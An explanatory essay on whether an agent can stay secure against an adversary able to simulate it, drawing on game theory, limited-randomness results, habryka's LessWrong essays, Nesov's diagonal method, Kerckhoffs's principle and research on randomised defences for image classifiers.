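# Can an agent stay secure against an adversary that can simulate it?

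## What a simulating adversary is and which protections are in question

A simulating adversary is an opponent that can run an agent's decision process, or closely predict it, before acting against the agent. The agent may be a person, a company or a computer program. In the game of matching pennies, for example, two players each lay down a penny at the same moment, heads or tails up. One player keeps both pennies if the faces match, and the other keeps both if they differ. If the player who needs a mismatch follows a fixed rule, such as "heads twice, then tails, then start again", an opponent who can run the rule can predict every penny and win every round by matching it. A player who flips a fair coin each time breaks even on average, even if the opponent knows they are doing so, unless the opponent can also predict the flips.

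In game theory, a payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. In matching pennies, the winner gets +1 and the loser gets −1. This makes it a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. A strategy is a complete plan of play. A pure strategy fixes the move, while a mixed strategy gives each move a probability and picks one at random. The player's expected payoff is the average over all possible draws. A best response is a strategy that earns the highest expected payoff against what the opponent is doing, and in a Nash equilibrium every player's strategy is a best response to the others. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because the loser of any fixed pair of moves would rather switch. In its only equilibrium, each player chooses by flipping a fair coin.

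The guaranteed minimum, or maximin value, is the best expected payoff an agent can secure whatever its opponent does. Each strategy has a worst case, which is its expected payoff against the most damaging opponent, and the guaranteed minimum is the highest of these. In matching pennies, always showing the same side has a worst case of −1 and flipping a fair coin has a worst case of 0, so the guaranteed minimum is 0. If the opponent can predict how the coin will land, the guaranteed minimum falls to −1.

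In zero-sum games the guaranteed minimum equals the equilibrium payoff (the minimax theorem), but in other games the two can differ. For example, two friends might each gain 1 if they go to the same one of two cafés and nothing otherwise. Both going to the same café is an equilibrium worth 1 to each, yet neither can guarantee more than one half without relying on the other. If one friend could simulate the other's choice, both would benefit, so the harm in matching pennies comes from the conflict of interest as well as from the prediction.

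### Two kinds of simulation

Whether a random draw protects the agent depends on what the simulation reveals. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) separates two cases using a game of rock-paper-scissors. Bob sends a robot to play for him, and Alice may analyse it beforehand. The robot, Uniform-bot, uses an internal random number generator to choose rock, paper or scissors with probability one third each. Exact-move simulation (the paper's term is "pure-strategy simulation") reveals the result of the draw and therefore the robot's move, so Alice wins every time. Mixed-strategy simulation reveals only the three probabilities, which don't help Alice because all three moves are equally likely.

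This protection works only if the agent makes its random choice after the adversary last examines it. Suppose Bob owns three robots, each of which can make only one move, and picks one at random before the game. Over many games, his moves look just like Uniform-bot's. But Alice examines the robot after Bob has picked it, so, as Kovařík and colleagues point out, she can predict its move exactly with either kind of simulation.

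*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives a way to measure the gap between the two kinds of simulation. It defines the value of information of simulation as the simulator's average payoff from responding to each actual move, minus the most it could earn on average by knowing only the probabilities. If a win at rock-paper-scissors pays 1 and a loss costs 1, this value is 1 against Uniform-bot. It is 0 against a robot that always plays rock, because the probabilities already reveal its move. The 2023 paper assumes exact-move simulation throughout, so its simulator is a much stronger opponent than the one in the 2024 paper.

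Both papers also let only one side simulate. Two players cannot both win by simulating each other. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe that rock-paper-scissors produces a version of the liar paradox ("this sentence is not true") once each player can predict the other better than chance. Each would use its prediction to change its own move, and the change would falsify the other's prediction. The cases of interest here are therefore those in which one party can model the other but cannot be modeled in return.

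### What the adversary may have

The weakest adversary has only a record of the agent's past behaviour, but even this is often enough to predict people better than chance. Players who try to be random in repeated matching pennies switch between heads and tails too often, so a practised opponent can guess their next choice more than half the time. If the players flipped a fair coin instead, the record would not help the opponent guess.

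An adversary with a surrogate model, an imperfect stand-in learned from the behaviour of the agent or of similar agents, can try out situations the agent has never met. Its predictions fail wherever the surrogate behaves differently from the agent. An adversary that has the agent's own program avoids this error, but it may also need the agent's memory and random draws to predict what the agent will do next.

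A full copy of an agent includes its program, its memory and its random seed, the short number from which a computer calculates a long series of random-looking numbers. An adversary with all three can reproduce the series and so predict the agent's exact moves (exact-move simulation). The agent can still hide its next move if it takes its random numbers from a physical source, such as electronic noise, after the adversary has made the copy.

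An adversary that has the program but not the seed can sometimes work out the seed from play. Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, study a player who has fewer coin flips than rounds. Suppose the player has 60 flips for 100 rounds. Any program that stretches those flips into 100 moves can produce at most 2^60 different sequences. The opponent lists them all and plays each round to beat the move that most of the remaining sequences have in that round. After the player moves, the opponent removes the sequences that don't match.

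The proof that this works adds the pennies won to the bits of information gained about which sequence the player is using. An even split among the remaining sequences yields no expected winnings but a full bit of information, while a lopsided split yields more money but less information. The sum is at least one per round on average. Since there are only 60 bits to learn, the expected winnings over 100 rounds are at least 40 pennies. In general, a player who lacks a fraction γ of the flips loses at least γ per round on average, and the loss reaches zero only with one fresh flip per round.

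### Predicting, searching and delivering

To attack an agent it can simulate, an adversary needs three separate abilities, which arguments about simulation often conflate. It must predict what the agent would do in a given situation. It must search all possible situations for an exploit, which is a situation where the agent's actions benefit the adversary and go against the agent's own aims. It must also deliver the exploit by bringing the real agent into that situation.

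A fraudster who perfectly knew the mind of a clerk who approves payments could predict how the clerk would react to any letter. The fraudster would still have to find a letter that leads to a wrongful payment, among more possible letters than anyone could test, and perhaps no such letter exists. The fraudster would then have to get the letter past the mail room and to the clerk while the clerk is in the state of mind the simulation assumed. These steps of search and delivery are easy to overlook in matching pennies, where there are only two possible moves and delivery means putting down a coin. Results about matching pennies are therefore about prediction, and they carry over to richer settings only to the extent that search and delivery are easy there too.

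habryka (2025), in *Diagonalization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, divides the attack a little differently. The adversary gathers information about the agent's inner workings to build a model, samples the model to extract predictions, and then identifies inputs that reliably produce the actions it wants. (Diagonalization, a word that comes from set theory, here means choosing one's action by predicting another agent's response and stepping outside what that agent can anticipate.) Gathering and sampling are both parts of prediction, and identifying inputs is search. Delivery has no step of its own. In a footnote habryka concedes that an agent which ignores some sources of information may force its opponent into costlier actions, and that the model does not count such costs. That is a real gap, because in practice the cost of delivery may decide whether an attack is worth making.

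Security also depends on where the adversary searches for a working attack. The 2023 paper by Kovařík and colleagues contains a game in which two people can earn money together, after which one of them locks the profit behind a four-letter password, chosen from 456,976 possibilities. The other partner gets 100 by leaving the money alone and 200 by guessing the password, but a wrong guess leads to prison and a payoff of −999. At those odds, the partner doesn't guess. If the partner can simulate the choice of password cheaply, the first real guess succeeds, and the owner of the password, who foresees this, refuses the venture. Trial and error could easily find a four-letter password, so it protects the profit only because every guess is made in the open, where a wrong one is punished. Offline search, which means trying attacks on a copy or model out of the real agent's sight, removes this protection.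 The kind of simulation matters here too. If the owner draws the password at random, mixed-strategy simulation shows only that all 456,976 passwords are equally likely.

### The protections

Security engineers' existing defences each hinder a different part of the attack. A secret, such as the PIN of a bank card, is a fact that the adversary's model lacks. It blocks prediction only while the adversary doesn't know it, so it fails against an adversary with a full copy of the agent's memory. Randomness also blocks prediction, up to the limits described above. For example, a shop may have a machine at the exit that randomly picks which customers must open their bags. Erratic behaviour is a poor substitute for randomness, because a good enough model of an erratic person reproduces the erratic behaviour too.

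An agent can also restrict its inputs, as people do when they ignore calls from unknown numbers. This leaves the adversary fewer situations to search and fewer ways to deliver what it finds. Restricting the agent's actions limits the damage an attack can do. For example, a cash machine with a fixed daily limit keeps to that limit even if a thief knows everything about the machine. Monitoring means watching for signs of an attack and reacting to them, as a bank does when it blocks a card after three wrong PINs. It works against trials on the real agent, but the password game shows that it can do little about trials elsewhere.

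Another group of safeguards is based on bounded rationality, the fact that real decision-makers have limited computing power, memory and time. The term "bounded-rationality protection" covers two different things. The first is protection that relies on the adversary's limits. When a browser opens an encrypted connection to a bank, an eavesdropper may know the encryption method in full and still be unable to compute the key. The second is a simple rule that helps a limited agent avoid being outwitted, such as never giving card details to anyone who calls, however convincing the story, and calling the bank back on the number printed on the card.

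Limits on the adversary's computation can protect a player in matching pennies. An opponent who lists 2^60 sequences has to handle about a billion billion of them, and each further coin flip doubles the work. Budinich and Fortnow consider games in which both players must keep their calculations within polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of rounds. They show that a player can use far fewer flips than rounds (the square root of the number of rounds, for example, or any smaller power) and stay within a negligible margin of equilibrium in long enough games if and only if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, though most of modern cryptography assumes it. In the theorem's setting, each player can run any strategy the other might use, so the protection comes entirely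 from the difficulty of finding the right seed.

The protection fails if one-way functions do not exist. According to *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015), an efficient opponent could then gain a noticeable advantage over any player whose supply of randomness grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The paper leaves open, even for matching pennies, whether that advantage could be a constant amount per round, as it is for an opponent with unlimited computing power.

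Simple rules can protect an agent without any assumption about the adversary's computing power. The argument for them rests on Demski and Garrabrant's point that a powerful predictor can steer an agent by choosing what to tell it, but the agent chooses its pattern of responses in the first place and can set that pattern to its own advantage. For example, a fraudster on the phone may predict perfectly that someone will hang up and call the bank back, but can't use that prediction against them. The rule fails when following it causes the harm, for instance if the fraudster has sent out a fake bank card with a false phone number on it.

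### Four views

Disagreement about how much these protections are worth against a simulating adversary comes down to four views.

- An agent whose opponent can cheaply predict everything it does, and so in effect "contains" it, can count on its guaranteed minimum and little more.
- Protections that designers built for an adversary who already knows how the system works, such as secret keys and fresh random draws, still hold when that adversary can also run the system.
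- Simulation can leave the simulated agent better off, because others will trust and cooperate with an agent whose conduct they can check in advance.
- The main danger is undetected offline search, which lets an adversary fail as often as it likes on a copy and show the real agent only the attempt that works.

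## The view that a simulated agent keeps only its guaranteed minimum

Oliver Habryka, who writes on LessWrong as habryka, argues that an agent has few choices left against an opponent that can predict it completely. His November 2025 essay is about conflict with a "strictly more competent" opponent, meaning one that can predict everything the agent will do, including how the agent will react to the opponent's predictions, and can repeat the prediction as often as it likes.

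An opponent that can simulate the agent can treat it like any other part of the environment. It predicts how the agent would react to each possible move, then picks the move with the best result for itself. If there are few moves and the agent is deterministic (it always reacts to the same situation in the same way), the opponent can try them all. If there are many moves and the agent acts partly at random, habryka suggests something like gradient descent, which starts from one move and adjusts it in small steps in the direction that most improves the result. Trying to outguess the opponent doesn't help the agent, because the opponent predicts how the agent will model it and exploits the errors in that model.

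According to habryka, the agent's best option is to assume that the opponent will reply optimally and to play for its own guaranteed minimum. It may then "eke out a bit of utility along the way" if the opponent plays less than optimally. The size of that minimum depends on whether the opponent can predict the agent's exact moves or only the probabilities with which it chooses them (its mixed strategy). The essay doesn't distinguish between the two, but "everything the agent will do", taken literally, means predicting exact moves, in which case playing randomly doesn't help.

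### The attack as a formula

A comment that habryka wrote under his slightly earlier essay *Paranoia* (2025) describes the attack more exactly. The agent learns about the world through a number of channels, and the opponent controls some of them. Write c for the inputs the opponent controls, u for the inputs it doesn't control, f for the agent's decision rule and a* for the action the opponent wants. The opponent then looks for a value of c such that

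f(c, u) = a* for every possible u.

Suppose a clerk approves a payment if at least two of three signs are present: an emailed invoice, a phone call from the supplier, and a delivery note from the firm's own warehouse. A fraudster who fakes the email and the call gets paid whether or not there is a delivery note, and so has solved the formula. If the clerk instead requires the delivery note and one other sign, no combination of emails and calls works without the note, so the formula has no solution, however well the fraudster can predict the clerk.

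This is a strict standard for a successful attack, and habryka adds that a very strong correlation may be enough in place of a guarantee. The condition would then be

Pr[f(c, u) = a*] ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is the failure rate the opponent will accept. He says that the details matter a lot here, but he sets them aside. In the example, if the supplier delivers so often that a fresh note is on file 19 days out of 20, a fraudster who fakes an email on a random day gets past the stricter rule 95% of the time. A fraudster who can also see the warehouse's files does better still by waiting for a day with a note. The agent's safety therefore depends on how predictable its surroundings are, as well as on how predictable it is itself.

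### A countermeasure for each step

In habryka's account, an attacker gathers information, samples a model of the agent and searches for inputs. He offers a countermeasure from *Paranoia* for each step. The agent can keep adversaries away, which makes it harder for them to gather information. (The essay labels this a defence against "step 2", but gathering information is step 1.) The agent can also make itself unpredictable, so that sampling takes more resources, and cut itself off from the inputs that an opponent can most easily control, which makes the search harder.

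Keeping adversaries away works only if the agent can tell who they are. *Paranoia* gives the example of the American hunt for Soviet spies after the Second World War. In 1947 President Truman ordered loyalty checks on all federal civil servants. In 1953 the government executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg for espionage, amid protests from people who thought they were innocent or the sentence was too harsh. It did not publish the decoded Soviet messages showing that Julius Rosenberg worked in a spy ring until 1995. According to habryka, it is so hard to prove that someone is a spy that trying to do so tends to make people more suspicious and less responsive to evidence, which leads to further purges. He also warns that a purge can go so far that only "competent schemers" remain. A simulating adversary makes this worse, because it can predict how the agent looks for spies and prepare its own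 people to avoid detection.

As an example of unpredictability, habryka cites President Nixon's "madman theory": Nixon wanted North Vietnam to believe that he might do anything to end the war, even use nuclear weapons. A commenter objected that this was really a threat, which works by frightening the opponent and doesn't require them to be unsure what comes next. The objection seems right, and more ordinary unpredictability has problems too. Another commenter pointed out that people who do whatever feels random can still be predictable, as happens with players of matching pennies. In reply, habryka said that people nearly always have enough true randomness available, outside a few narrow cases in computer security. That is plausible, since a coin is enough for most purposes, but people have to use the randomness available to them.

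The claim that randomness makes prediction harder also depends on the opponent learning by sampling. If the opponent has to watch a model of the agent act many times to estimate how often it does each thing, a more random agent takes longer to predict. But habryka concedes in a footnote that one can predict a program without sampling from it. An opponent that reads the instruction "flip a coin, then go left or right" knows the probabilities immediately.

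Cutting off inputs is the most common of the three countermeasures. A general who suspects that the enemy is feeding false reports to his spies stops listening to the spies. American courts keep much of the relevant evidence from juries so that neither side's lawyers can trick the jurors. The agent replaces f(c, u) with a rule g(u) that ignores c. The opponent can no longer influence the decision, but the agent also loses whatever was true and useful in c.

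Governments face this drawback when they accept only official numbers. Samuel Adams, a CIA analyst during the Vietnam War, found what he took to be strong evidence that the enemy had 600,000 fighters, when the earlier estimate was 250,000. By his own account, a senior colleague told him that the agency couldn't use even a lowered figure of 500,000 because "it wasn't official". A conference then settled on 299,000, after the head of the agency had left its analysts no choice but to accept the military's numbers. Such a rule stops people from slipping in their own figures, but it gives great power to whoever sets the official one.

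An agent can also cut off a source that was never hostile. Early in the Covid pandemic, habryka stopped listening to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because he believed it was lying about masks. One commenter replied that its early advice came at least partly from a mistaken belief about how the virus spread. If so, habryka mistook an error for deception, and the right response was to keep listening and correct for the error.

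### Why two agents can't both outpredict each other

Two deterministic agents cannot both predict each other perfectly and both act on the prediction to win, as the rock-paper-scissors version of the liar paradox showed. The same contradiction arises in matching pennies. If heads is 0 and tails is 1, the player who wants a match plays a = b, and the player who wants a mismatch plays b = 1 − a. Together these give a = ½, but a must be 0 or 1.

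This contradiction comes from the conflict, not from prediction alone. If two friends each want to be in the same café as the other, their choices must satisfy a = b and b = a, which has two solutions. The first version of habryka's essay wrongly claimed that mutual prediction is always impossible because it would lead to an infinite regress. A commenter replied that there is no regress by default, since one can write a Python program that prints a Java program that prints the original Python program, and neither is "bigger" than the other. The problem arises only when one agent acts contrary to the other's prediction.

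The revised essay limits the claim to zero-sum games "without nash equilibria". This must mean games without an equilibrium in pure strategies, since its example, rock-paper-scissors, has one in mixed strategies. If a zero-sum game has a pure equilibrium, two perfect predictors can both play it, and each gets its guaranteed minimum. The image of a large agent containing a small one therefore suits a one-sided conflict. In the comments, habryka agreed that he had not meant to rank all agents by size.

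### Nesov's diagonal step

The earliest use of "diagonalization" in this sense that habryka could find is by Vladimir_Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*. There the agent that diagonalizes is the one being predicted. Nesov starts from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. If a universal predictor could answer this for every program, a programmer could write one that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite of what was predicted. The predictor would be wrong about that program, so no universal predictor can exist.

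An agent can use the same trick against predictors that do exist. It simulates the predictor, waits for a conclusion about itself, and does the opposite. The agent must know how the predictor works and have enough computing power to finish the predictor's calculation and still have time to act. If the predictor takes a million steps, the agent needs roughly a million steps plus a few more, unless it knows a shortcut. The predictor runs out of steps before it reaches an answer, and Vladimir_Nesov notes that a careful predictor then makes no prediction rather than a false one.

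The diagonal step is therefore of little use to an agent with less computing power than its opponent, although such an agent needs protection most. The opponent can instead use the step to hide its own plans while it reads the agent's. This connects Nesov's use of "diagonalization" to habryka's. In the comments, habryka explained that he wanted a word for the wider practice of simulating others to get around their predictions, and he considered "leveling", a poker term. A commenter then objected that diagonalization is something an agent does against a predictor, not something the predictor does.

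Nesov's main aim was to stop an agent from predicting itself. He considers agents that decide by proving statements of the form "if I do this, my payoff is that". One of his examples is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent may take either the first of two boxes or both. The first box contains 1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. The second always contains 1,000. With an accurate predictor, taking one box pays 1,000,000 and taking both pays 1,000. But if the agent takes both, the statement "if I take one box, I get 0" is also true, because in logic a conditional with a false first half is always true. An agent that happened to prove this statement first would take both boxes, and its choice would make the statement true.

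To prevent this, the agent first searches for proofs about its own action. If it finds a proof that it won't do something, it does that thing. If the proof system proves only truths, the search never finds such a proof, because the agent would make its conclusion false. Suppose the correct payoffs have proofs no longer than some length L. If a proof within that length also showed that taking one box pays 0, the agent could combine it with the proof that taking one box pays 1,000,000 to prove, in a little more than 2L, that it won't take one box. A search covering all proofs up to that length would find this one, which is impossible. So the misleading proof can't exist within length L, and the agent decides using the correct payoffs. The method requires L to be known in advance. A commenter pointed out that a longer search may itself lengthen the proofs about the agent, and Nesov agreed that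 the argument needs a limit that still holds for the longer search.

More computing power can hurt an agent in Nesov's setting. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is weak and the agent can simulate it, the agent treats the prediction as a settled fact, and taking both boxes is always worth 1,000 more than taking one. The predictor has to expect this, so it leaves the first box empty. Nesov suggests that the agent should use a diagonal step to avoid working out the prediction too early, so that the predictor can reason about the agent. He lists it as an open problem to prove that this works.

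### Ignoring arguments and following fixed rules

An agent that can't out-predict its adversary can refuse to compete. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander first published in 2013, defends people who won't change their minds when they hear a good argument. When he was young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and found him obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth when he read other writers like Velikovsky. All of them were convincing, but their theories contradicted one another, so he concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and should accept what the professors say.

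Alexander gives a reason from probability theory. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the argument = odds before × P(convincing | claim true) / P(convincing | claim false).

Suppose a claim has a 1% chance of being true. If 90% of true claims of this kind come with a convincing argument and only 10% of false ones do, the fraction is 9, and hearing such an argument raises the chance to about 8%. If 90% of false ones do too, the fraction is 1 and the chance stays at 1%. Alexander was thinking of skilled talkers, but an opponent that can rehearse its arguments on a model of the listener could bring the fraction down to 1 on almost any subject, including those on which the listener's judgement is normally good.

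Alexander acknowledges that this defence has a drawback, because a listener who rejects whatever sounds weird will also reject weird claims that are true. In some circles, "astrology doesn't work" is such a claim. He writes that the few people who follow arguments wherever they lead are more likely to become terrorists or to believe in homeopathy, but only they can discover that something everybody believes is wrong. He is glad that both kinds of people exist. Medicine has found a compromise in which doctors ignore most new studies, however plausible, until other studies have confirmed them and specialised institutes have reviewed the results, which is slower but makes doctors harder to fool.

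Fixed rules can protect an agent's actions in the way this attitude protects its beliefs. One commenter on habryka's essay recommended doing nothing where possible and otherwise following protocol, because an agent that does only a few things gives an opponent few actions to try to induce. Attackers often work by pushing a target out of its routine. A hacker gets a computer into a state its designers overlooked, and a con artist persuades an employee to make an exception to procedure. The commenter also warned against acting erratically when an opponent can fully predict the agent, because the erratic action may be what the opponent wanted. In reply, habryka accepted that warning.

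The researcher Richard Ngo made a related suggestion in the comments on *Paranoia*. He thinks people should choose whatever has the best consequences in friendly surroundings, rely on good character in more hostile ones, and follow strict duties in the most hostile. Each approach gives an opponent fewer "degrees of freedom to exploit" than the one before. An opponent who can arrange the apparent consequences can get someone who weighs consequences to do almost anything, but cannot get someone who never lies to tell a lie.

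A rule harms the agent whenever it gives the wrong answer. A night guard who never opens the museum door before morning can't be talked into letting a thief in, but he also keeps out the fire brigade. If the museum makes an exception for fires, a thief can set off the alarm. Each exception makes the decision depend again on an input that an outsider can control, so the rule is most useful where real emergencies are rare or where the agent can confirm them in a way the opponent can't fake.

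### Where the view is weakest

The conclusion that the agent keeps only its guaranteed minimum depends on prediction that is perfect and takes little compute. habryka says himself that this is an extreme case, that it runs into the limits of what anyone can compute, and that he doesn't know how to weaken it into something more realistic. His three steps describe a more realistic opponent, but not how much that opponent gains. In matching pennies, an opponent that predicts correctly with probability p wins 2p − 1 per round on average, which is 0.8 at 90% accuracy and 0.2 at 60%. There is no such simple formula for richer situations, where even an opponent whose predictions take no compute may have more inputs than it can search.

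The model is also zero-sum. Planning for the worst case makes sense if the opponent gains from every loss the agent suffers, but most opponents want something in particular. A burglar who can predict a household perfectly takes the jewellery and has no reason to burn the house down. The household is worse off but still far above its worst case. When interests partly agree, as with the two friends and the cafés, a player who can predict the other may use that ability to benefit both. habryka admits that one can't learn much about such gains from the model, though he thinks one of the best responses to a deceptive environment is to get better at reasoning from first principles, which is a gain of this kind.

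The model has only two parties, so it leaves out auditors, contracts and courts. This is a serious omission, because people who deal with deceptive opponents routinely rely on third parties. Commenters on *Paranoia* mentioned warranties, customer reviews and recommendations from friends. In the formula, an honest auditor is an additional input that the opponent doesn't control, like the warehouse note in the clerk's case, and one such input can be enough to leave the opponent without a solution. Keeping the auditor honest is difficult, though. *Paranoia* describes a dishonest used-car dealer who also runs the inspection business and the business that certifies the inspectors. One commenter's remedy was to do as a dictator does when he surrounds himself with people he knew before he came to power, when nobody had much reason to lie to him.

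Commenters also disputed that keeping adversaries away, being unpredictable and cutting off inputs are the only strategies. One counted five: blocking information from the adversary, blocking information to the adversary, denying the adversary control over things one cares about, retaliating, and acting at random. The commenter then divided the last into playing for the best worst case and merely being erratic, and also advised keeping to protocol. habryka defended his list by saying that he had varied everything in his simple model that it made sense to vary, though he allowed that he might lack imagination. He does seem to have left something out, because the formula contains the rule f, and an agent can limit the actions that f can produce. If f can't produce the harmful action a*, an opponent who knows the agent completely and chooses every input still can't get it. An agent can also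 change what an action can do, for example by taking its name off a joint bank account, which leaves the agent just as predictable.

Ngo's main objection suggests that even this minimum may not be guaranteed. To choose the action with the best worst case, an agent has to know what the worst cases are. In chess every legal move is known, but outside such games, Ngo asked, what if the adversary "does something that you didn't even think of?" habryka replied that a very large attack surface (all the points at which an opponent can get at the agent) and a more intelligent adversary were enough to explain the problem. Ngo answered that the defender often doesn't know what its attack surface is. Someone guarding a long border, by contrast, at least knows where the border runs. If an agent computes its minimum from an incomplete list of attacks, an attack missing from the list could leave it with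 less.

Planning for the worst is also hard to do in moderation. The best formula Ngo knew of for this is the Hurwicz criterion, which scores an action as

α × (worst outcome) + (1 − α) × (best outcome),

where a higher α means more caution. He called it very hacky, because it ignores everything in between. Suppose two investments can each lose 10 at worst and gain 100 at best, but one usually gains 90 and the other usually loses 5. They get the same score whatever the value of α.

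A familiar problem in computer security is that some attacks exist that the defender hasn't thought of. In a dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the habit of imagining attacks and blocking each one "ordinary paranoia". He describes it as the easier half of security and says that people who have mastered only this half tend to overestimate how safe they are.

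Cutting off inputs and following fixed rules hold up better here because they don't depend on a list of attacks. Ngo compares a bacterium with a cell in the human body. The bacterium lives among enemies and needs a strong boundary, while the body cell can let most things in because the chemicals around it are mostly there for its benefit. The boundary protects the bacterium from substances it has never encountered. Similarly, an office that accepts instructions only by registered letter doesn't have to imagine every trick someone could play by phone or email. But it does have to know all the ways instructions can reach it, and the rule won't help if a former employee can still log in to the payment system.

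## The view that protections built for an informed adversary still hold

For more than a century, cipher designers have planned for an enemy who knows how their systems work. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers. One of them, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns the method, as long as the key stays secret. Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) also assumes that the enemy knows everything about the system except the key. Designers rely on the key's secrecy because an army can change a key overnight but can't quickly replace a method that thousands of soldiers have learned.

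An adversary that can simulate an agent is much like an enemy who has captured a cipher machine and can run it on any message with any key. On this view, capturing the machine helps the enemy little if its designers assumed from the start that the enemy would get one.

Shannon proved that some ciphers withstand even an enemy with unlimited computing power. The standard example is the one-time pad. The sender writes the message as a string of 0s and 1s and flips a coin for each digit, changing the digit on heads and leaving it alone on tails. The receiver, who has a copy of the flips, undoes the changes. An enemy who intercepts 1011 can try all 16 possible sequences of four flips, but these give each of the 16 possible four-digit messages once, so the enemy learns nothing about which one the sender wrote.

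But the sender needs a fresh flip for every digit. Shorter keys, like the random seeds in Budinich and Fortnow's games, protect only against an adversary with limited computing power. Neither kind of key helps once the adversary has copied it.

### Announcing a random strategy in advance

Game theory has a counterpart to Kerckhoffs's principle. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, applies to any zero-sum game between two players who each have a finite number of pure strategies. Write x for the first player's mixed strategy, y for the second player's, and E(x, y) for the first player's expected payoff. Then

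max_x min_y E(x, y) = min_y max_x E(x, y).

On the left side, the first player announces x and the second picks the most damaging reply. On the right side, the second player announces y and the first picks the best reply. Because the two sides are equal, a player who has chosen the best mixed strategy loses nothing by announcing it. The strategy's worst case already includes an opponent who knows its probabilities.

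Suppose a customs boat can watch one of two harbours each night. A smuggler gains 3 by landing unseen at the large harbour, 1 by landing unseen at the small one, and nothing if the boat is there. Customs loses whatever the smuggler gains. If the boat watches the large harbour with probability ¾ each night, the smuggler expects ¼ × 3 = 0.75 at the large harbour and ¾ × 1 = 0.75 at the small one. Customs could publish these odds and the smuggler would do no better. Customs can't lower this figure, because a smuggler who picks the large harbour with probability ¼ expects 0.75 wherever the boat goes.

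The theorem doesn't cover a smuggler who learns each night's draw before setting out. That smuggler always lands at the unwatched harbour and gains ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5 on average. Customs would do better to stop randomizing and watch the large harbour every night, which limits the loss to 1.

### The guess-the-number game

A game from the 2023 paper by Kovařík and colleagues shows how much depends on this difference. A hider picks a whole number from 1 to N, and a guesser names one. If the numbers match, the hider pays the guesser 1. Otherwise the guesser pays the hider 1. With N = 100 and every number equally likely, the hider expects

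0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.98,

or 1 − 2/N in general. To secure this, the hider has to choose evenly. If the hider picks the number 7 three times in a hundred and no number more often, a guesser who knows the odds always says 7, and the hider's expected payoff falls to 1 − 2 × 0.03 = 0.94.

With mixed-strategy simulation, the guesser learns only that each number has a 1% chance, so the hider keeps 0.98. In their 2024 paper, Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that every equilibrium of a game remains an equilibrium when one player gets the option to pay for mixed-strategy simulation. In equilibrium, that player already plays a best response to the other's probabilities, so they would gain nothing by paying for the simulation.

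If the guesser can simulate the hider's exact move for free, it names the right number every time and the hider gets −1. A fee for simulating protects the hider only if it is very high. When the hider chooses each number with equal probability, learning the number raises the guesser's expected payoff from −0.98 to 1, a gain of 1.98. If the fee is lower than that, the guesser does best by simulating every time, and the hider still gets −1.

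Proposition 22 in the 2023 paper extends part of this to all zero-sum games. If the simulator's equilibrium payoff without simulation is v, then in every equilibrium with the option to simulate, at any price, the simulator gets at least v and the simulated player gets at most −v. When simulation isn't subsidised, this follows because the simulator can secure v by ignoring the option and playing its old strategy. The game is zero-sum apart from the fee, so the other player gets at most −v. A defender in a zero-sum game therefore does no better, and may do worse, when its adversary can simulate it.

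This view is compatible with habryka's claim that a simulated agent keeps only its guaranteed minimum, but it adds that the agent's designers can often raise that minimum. Increasing the options from 2 numbers to 100 raises it from 0 to 0.98 if the draw stays hidden. The minimum can still be low. If the hider loses 1,000 instead of 1 on a match, choosing every number with equal probability is still the best strategy, and the hider can still announce it safely, but the expected payoff is now 0.99 − 10 = −9.01. An agent in that position should avoid the game if it can.

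### Attackers who can try again

In the guess-the-number game, the guesser loses something with every wrong guess. If failures carry no penalty and one success is enough, a random defence is less likely to hold with each further attempt. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, chance of failing all of 100 independent attempts, so it has about a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once.

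Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. They studied programs that label pictures, which attackers try to fool by altering the pictures slightly. A defence called randomised smoothing makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each and takes the most common label. With fresh noise each time, a defence that labels a picture correctly with probability p does so N times in a row with probability p^N, which shrinks towards zero as N grows unless p is 1. If the defence uses the same noise every time, its label for that picture never changes, so an attacker gains nothing by submitting the picture again. In tests on a standard set of small photographs, the random version did worse than the fixed one against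 persistent attackers, even with the 100 copies per picture that its designers had used.

Lucas and colleagues also tested whether fixing the noise makes the defences easier to break for an attacker who knows exactly how they work. It made little difference to randomised smoothing once the defence used about five copies. DiffPure adds noise to a picture and then removes it with an image generator. Under attack, it labelled 88% of pictures correctly with fresh noise, 83% with two alternating noise patterns and 67% with a single pattern. With three patterns it did as well as with fresh noise. They conclude that most of the protection comes from the cleaning step, which is fair, but the 21-point loss with a single pattern contradicts their broader claim that fixing the noise does no harm.

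Whether an agent should fix its random choices depends on what the attacker can vary. Suppose the agent picks a random number from 1 to 100 and the attacker tries to guess it. If the number is fixed, an attacker who repeats the same guess gains nothing from extra attempts, but one who tries a new number each time is certain to find it within 100 attempts. If the agent draws again before each attempt, the chance of at least one match in 100 attempts is 63%. A fixed draw is also part of the program, so an attacker with a copy can work out what beats it before making a real attempt.

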